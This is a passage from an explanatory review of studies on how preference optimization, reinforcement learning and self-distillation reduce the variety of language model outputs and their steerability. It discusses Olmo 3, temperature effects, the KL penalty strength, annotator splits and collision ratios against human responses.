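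Preference optimization is the training stage closest to the theorem's setting, and it removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having less variety left to lose. When a model's responses all resemble one another, so do the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, which leaves little difference for training to amplify. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's variety.

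RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, although the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 has no KL penalty and the theorem alone might suggest that this stage would reduce variety the most. Much of the explanation is that every correct solution earns the same reward, so there is no incentive to drop one. The amount kept also varied with the type of reward, from 88% for the RL-Zero model rewarded for working code to 99% for the one rewarded for following instructions about format.

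The loss of variety also depends on a model's starting point. On grade-school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning, the largest loss in any stage after supervised fine-tuning. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it remained poor at the tasks, solving 50 to 61% of those problems on the first attempt, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

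### Variety that consisted of mistakes

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among only the correct responses on six tasks with checkable answers. The table shows how much of the total drop remained.

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable format rules | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57 to 64% |
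| Programming, MBPP | 38% |
| Programming, HumanEval | under 10% |

Almost all of the apparent collapse on HumanEval came from the removal of errors, but most of it on the format task was a narrowing among acceptable answers. Questions such as how to comfort a bereaved person have no correct answers to filter by, so this method can't be used on the cases that most worry the theorem's critics.

The narrowing also makes majority voting less useful. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one improves accuracy only if the samples don't all get the same questions wrong. On the grade-school problems, majority voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by 0.4%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

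### Reasoning format, chat templates and temperature

The loss of variety comes from what training did to the model's weights, not from how people run the model. When Karouzos and colleagues blocked the reasoning that Think models write out before they answer, accuracy fell by 18% on the grade-school problems and 32% on HumanEval, but almost no variety returned on any task.

Chat templates, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, may also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Yun and colleagues (2025) that links the two, but their own experiment changes only the reasoning step, so it doesn't separate the effect of a template from that of training.

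A sampling temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so values below 1 shift probability towards likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at T = 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. Using this temperature for all models keeps the comparison simple but can exaggerate the loss of diversity. Suppose one token decides between two replies, and the base model splits 60/40 while the trained model splits 90/10. At T = 1, two draws differ 48% of the time before training and 18% after, so 38% of the variety remains. At T = 0.6, the draws differ 45% of the time before training and 5% after, so 11% remains.

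Developers often run chatbots at low temperatures, so the smaller figure may be nearer to what users see, but it combines the effects of training and sampling. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that raising the temperature afterwards can't recover the variety that training removed.

### When a model teaches itself

In self-distillation, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the attempts. A copy of the model, acting as the teacher, then scores the other attempts given one correct attempt, and training moves the model towards those scores. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* shows that the optimal policy for this procedure has the same form as π_τ, but with the reward replaced by how much more probable a response becomes when the teacher is given the correct example. Two equally correct solutions get different scores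 if one resembles the examples more.

An invented case shows how this compounds. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40%, and both methods always work. After seeing an example, the teacher uses the example's method 99% of the time. With no penalty, the optimal student uses algebra 71% of the time after one round. If each later round takes its examples from the latest student, this rises to 88% after the second round and 97% after the third. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the optimal policy stays at 60/40 because both methods earn the same reward.

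Researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B using 16,000 artificial graphs. The model had to find a path to a target, and several paths existed, each through a chain of related words such as birds or fruits. The researchers measured variety of strategy, independent of wording, by counting the different chains that appeared in 64 attempts. Self-distillation produced the least variety. Reinforcement learning produced more, and adding a reward for trying different chains increased it further. On a test set that removed a link from some of the routes, self-distilled models failed completely because they had learned only the easy routes. Their single-attempt accuracy was good on the ordinary test set and on one with larger graphs, so an evaluation that used only those sets and sampled one answer per question would have missed the problem.

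A separate simulation had 100 possible actions, two groups of which earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning covered both groups at every positive penalty, while self-distillation settled on one group at every penalty strength the researchers tried. Their formula holds the teacher fixed, and in that case a strong enough penalty would return the policy to the starting model. In the simulation, the teacher changed along with the student, which is probably why the penalty didn't help. The work doesn't include disagreement among annotators, but it shows that a model can lose variety when the rewards don't favor one answer over another.

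### Varying the penalty and the annotators' split

The Olmo results don't isolate the effect of regularization strength, because the stages differ in data, method and length. Dierking and colleagues varied only the strength. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural values, including deference to authority and individualism. For each value, they trained one model towards each end, for a total of twelve runs per setting, and tested the models on held-out questions.

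The RLHF experiments used Llama-3.1. Reward models were trained on simulated annotators, and the policy was then trained on those rewards, at eight values of τ. The table gives the share of test questions on which the model assigned a higher probability to the favoured side's answer than to the other, when all the annotators favoured that side. The average share before training is 50% by construction.

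| τ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured side more likely | 52% | 57% | 69% | 90% | 91% | 96% | 86% | 92% |

The results broadly match the theory. The model stays near its starting opinions when the penalty is strong and chooses the favoured side on nearly every question when it is weak. The dip at 0.002 may be noise, since each setting has only one training run.

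The formula for π_τ also roughly explains when a model switches to the rewarded answer. The switch happens once the reward gap divided by τ exceeds the starting model's log-odds against that answer. On questions about authority, the median reward gap was 0.42, and the model trained to favour hierarchy switched between τ = 0.05 and 0.02, as the ratio rose from 8 to 21. On questions about competition and care, the median gap was only 0.08, and the model trained to favour competition switched between τ = 0.01 and 0.005, as the ratio rose from 8 to 16. Both models therefore switched in the same range of ratios, at very different values of τ. However, the second model switched back at τ = 0.001, which the formula can't explain.

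Dierking and colleagues then repeated the runs with divided annotators.

| Annotators | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, a 75/25 majority had the same effect as a unanimous one, as the theorem implies. The 55/45 majority won less often than it should have at such a small τ, probably because of the reward models. With unlimited data, a 55/45 split gives a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.20, but after only six or seven training updates, the median gap in these reward models was at most 0.01. Averaged over the twelve reward models, the majority's answer got the higher reward on only about two thirds of the test questions, and the policy preferred that answer on 70% of the questions. The policy seems to have closely followed rewards that didn't accurately reflect the annotators' opinions.

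An exact test would use prompts on which annotators split 51/49, vary τ, and record how often the model gives each reply. The experiment by Dierking and colleagues comes closest among these studies, but it differs in two ways. They created a 55/45 population by letting one side win on 55% of the questions and the other side on the rest, so nobody disagreed about any single question. Their score also counts only the questions on which one answer is more likely, so a probability of 51% counts the same as one of 99.99%, and the score can't test the theory's prediction of how large the gap will be.

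The multiple-choice scores also have a weakness. They compare the probabilities of the letters that label the two answers, but at τ = 0.1 the trained models gave those letters a combined probability of only 13%. A second test avoids this problem by removing the answer options and letting the models reply in their own words. Another language model then rated the stance of each reply from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the favoured side. The average was 4.42 at τ = 0.2, 5.50 at 0.02 and 6.16 at 0.001. These ratings measure opinion rather than wording, and they show that training on multiple-choice questions alone also changed the models' free writing.

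### Losing the ability to take the other side

Collapse would matter less if users could ask for a different view, so steerability seemed a promising alternative to random output. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models remain steerable after training towards one side. They told the models to answer according to a stated value and counted a question as steerable only if the model could follow instructions in both directions.

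Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1 on one side's answers reduced the steerable share from 88% to 0.9%. The models' success at identifying which answer matched the opposing value also fell, from 76% to 11%. They did better when writing in their own words. When told to argue for the opposing side, they scored 5.12 on the seven-point scale, down from 6.28 before training but still on the assigned side. The multiple-choice test therefore overstates the loss of steerability, although written responses also became less steerable.

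The effect of τ was less consistent. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker penalty reduced steerability more, as expected. More than 80% of questions stayed steerable at τ = 2, but fewer than 25% did at τ = 0.05. With RLHF in free writing, all the models lost steerability during training, and those with the strongest penalties ended lower, with an average score of 4.31 at τ = 0.1 compared with 5.38 at τ = 0.001. Raising τ to protect variety in the default answers may therefore not also improve steerability.

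Much of the loss was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the collapsed models on a single skill, recognizing which answer fits which value. Steerability rose to 95%, but the models still chose the favoured side by default on 90% of questions. Low steerability and a one-sided default can therefore have separate solutions.

They also propose a way to keep the default itself mixed. A developer sets a target share q(s) for each stance s, and training adds a penalty of 1/η times the KL divergence between the model's mix of stances and the target. As τ goes to zero, stance s keeps a share proportional to q(s)·exp(η·M(s)), where M(s) is the highest reward of any reply with that stance. The best wording takes over within each stance, but no stance with a positive target disappears. The resulting mix can differ from the target. With a 51/49 target, η = 1 and a gap of 1 between the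 best rewards, the favoured stance gets 74%. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of stances on one value closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of another value.

### Training that misses the optimum

Zhang and Ranganath tested win-rate optimization directly by training a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public preference datasets. To know the true preferences, they trained a judge model, relabelled the data with it, and used the same judge for the final evaluation. They tried the plain win rate and two transformed versions, four values of τ, and three sources of preference estimates, including the judge itself. The table gives the win rate against the starting model for the plain version with the judge's own preferences, which rules out estimation error as a cause.

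| τ | Helpfulness and harmlessness data | OpenAssistant data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 0.01 | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.001 | 65.3% | 52.1% |

In theory, lowering τ never lowers the win rate of the optimal policy, and no optimal policy does worse than the starting model's 50%. The measured win rates violate both predictions. In 19 of Zhang and Ranganath's 72 settings, the trained model ended below 50%, worse than the starting model. The final training loss predicted the win rate, while τ and the choice of objective did not, so how well the optimizer worked mattered more than the objective. Supervised fine-tuning, which has the lowest theoretical optimum, came close to it, while standard RLHF fell well short of its own.

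Such misses are easy to explain, because a policy's shortfall in the penalized objective is only τ times its KL divergence from π_τ. When τ is 0.001, a policy one nat from the optimum loses only 0.001. In the 51/49 case with a uniform π_ref, a model that keeps its even mixture is 4.3 nats from the optimum, and its objective is 0.0043 lower. Zhang and Ranganath give uncertainties of 0.3 to 4 percentage points for their win rates, so the full gain from collapsing on a near tie is about the size of the smallest uncertainty.

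The theorem therefore poorly predicts what happens on any one closely divided prompt, because the pull towards the majority's reply is tiny and noise in training can easily outweigh it. The minority's reply may still disappear, since a model that misses the optimum can still concentrate on one reply, and that reply may be the wrong one. Zhang and Ranganath measured win rates, not variety, so their results don't show which kind of failure occurred. When most annotators agree, the pull is up to fifty times stronger, and the theorem should predict the direction of training much better.

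### Models more varied than people

Most of this evidence compares a model with an earlier version of itself, but judging whether a model has too little variety requires comparing it with a human population. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* does this with a collision ratio, which is the probability that two of the model's responses match, divided by the probability that two people's responses match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On a question that splits people evenly between two answers, a model that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 2.

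The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, consistent with the idea that trained models are too uniform. On a collection of human solutions to programming problems, where the researchers measured similarity of program structure instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did.

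They then fine-tuned the models on the human responses. With enough data, the ratio moved towards 1 in every case, from above or below. The objective here is imitation, and a model that imitated people perfectly would split 51/49 wherever they do, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. The researchers prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, which is the divergence that imitation reduces.

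A model trained on limited data can be too uniform or too varied. Suppose people split 51/49 and repeated training runs give A a share of 61% half the time and 41% the other half. The average share is right, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time on average instead of 50%. Random error of this sort always makes models too uniform on average. Starting from a model that spreads its answers too widely has the opposite effect, and the net effect depends on which is larger. In experiments on artificial languages with known probabilities, training 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes produced both kinds of error.

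A ratio of 1 means only that the model's answers are as varied as people's. If 90% of people favour the secular reply and a model gives the faith-based one 90% of the time, the ratio is still 1, because two of the model's answers match as often as two people's do. Checking whether a model represents its annotators requires comparing each stance's share of the model's answers with its share among the annotators.
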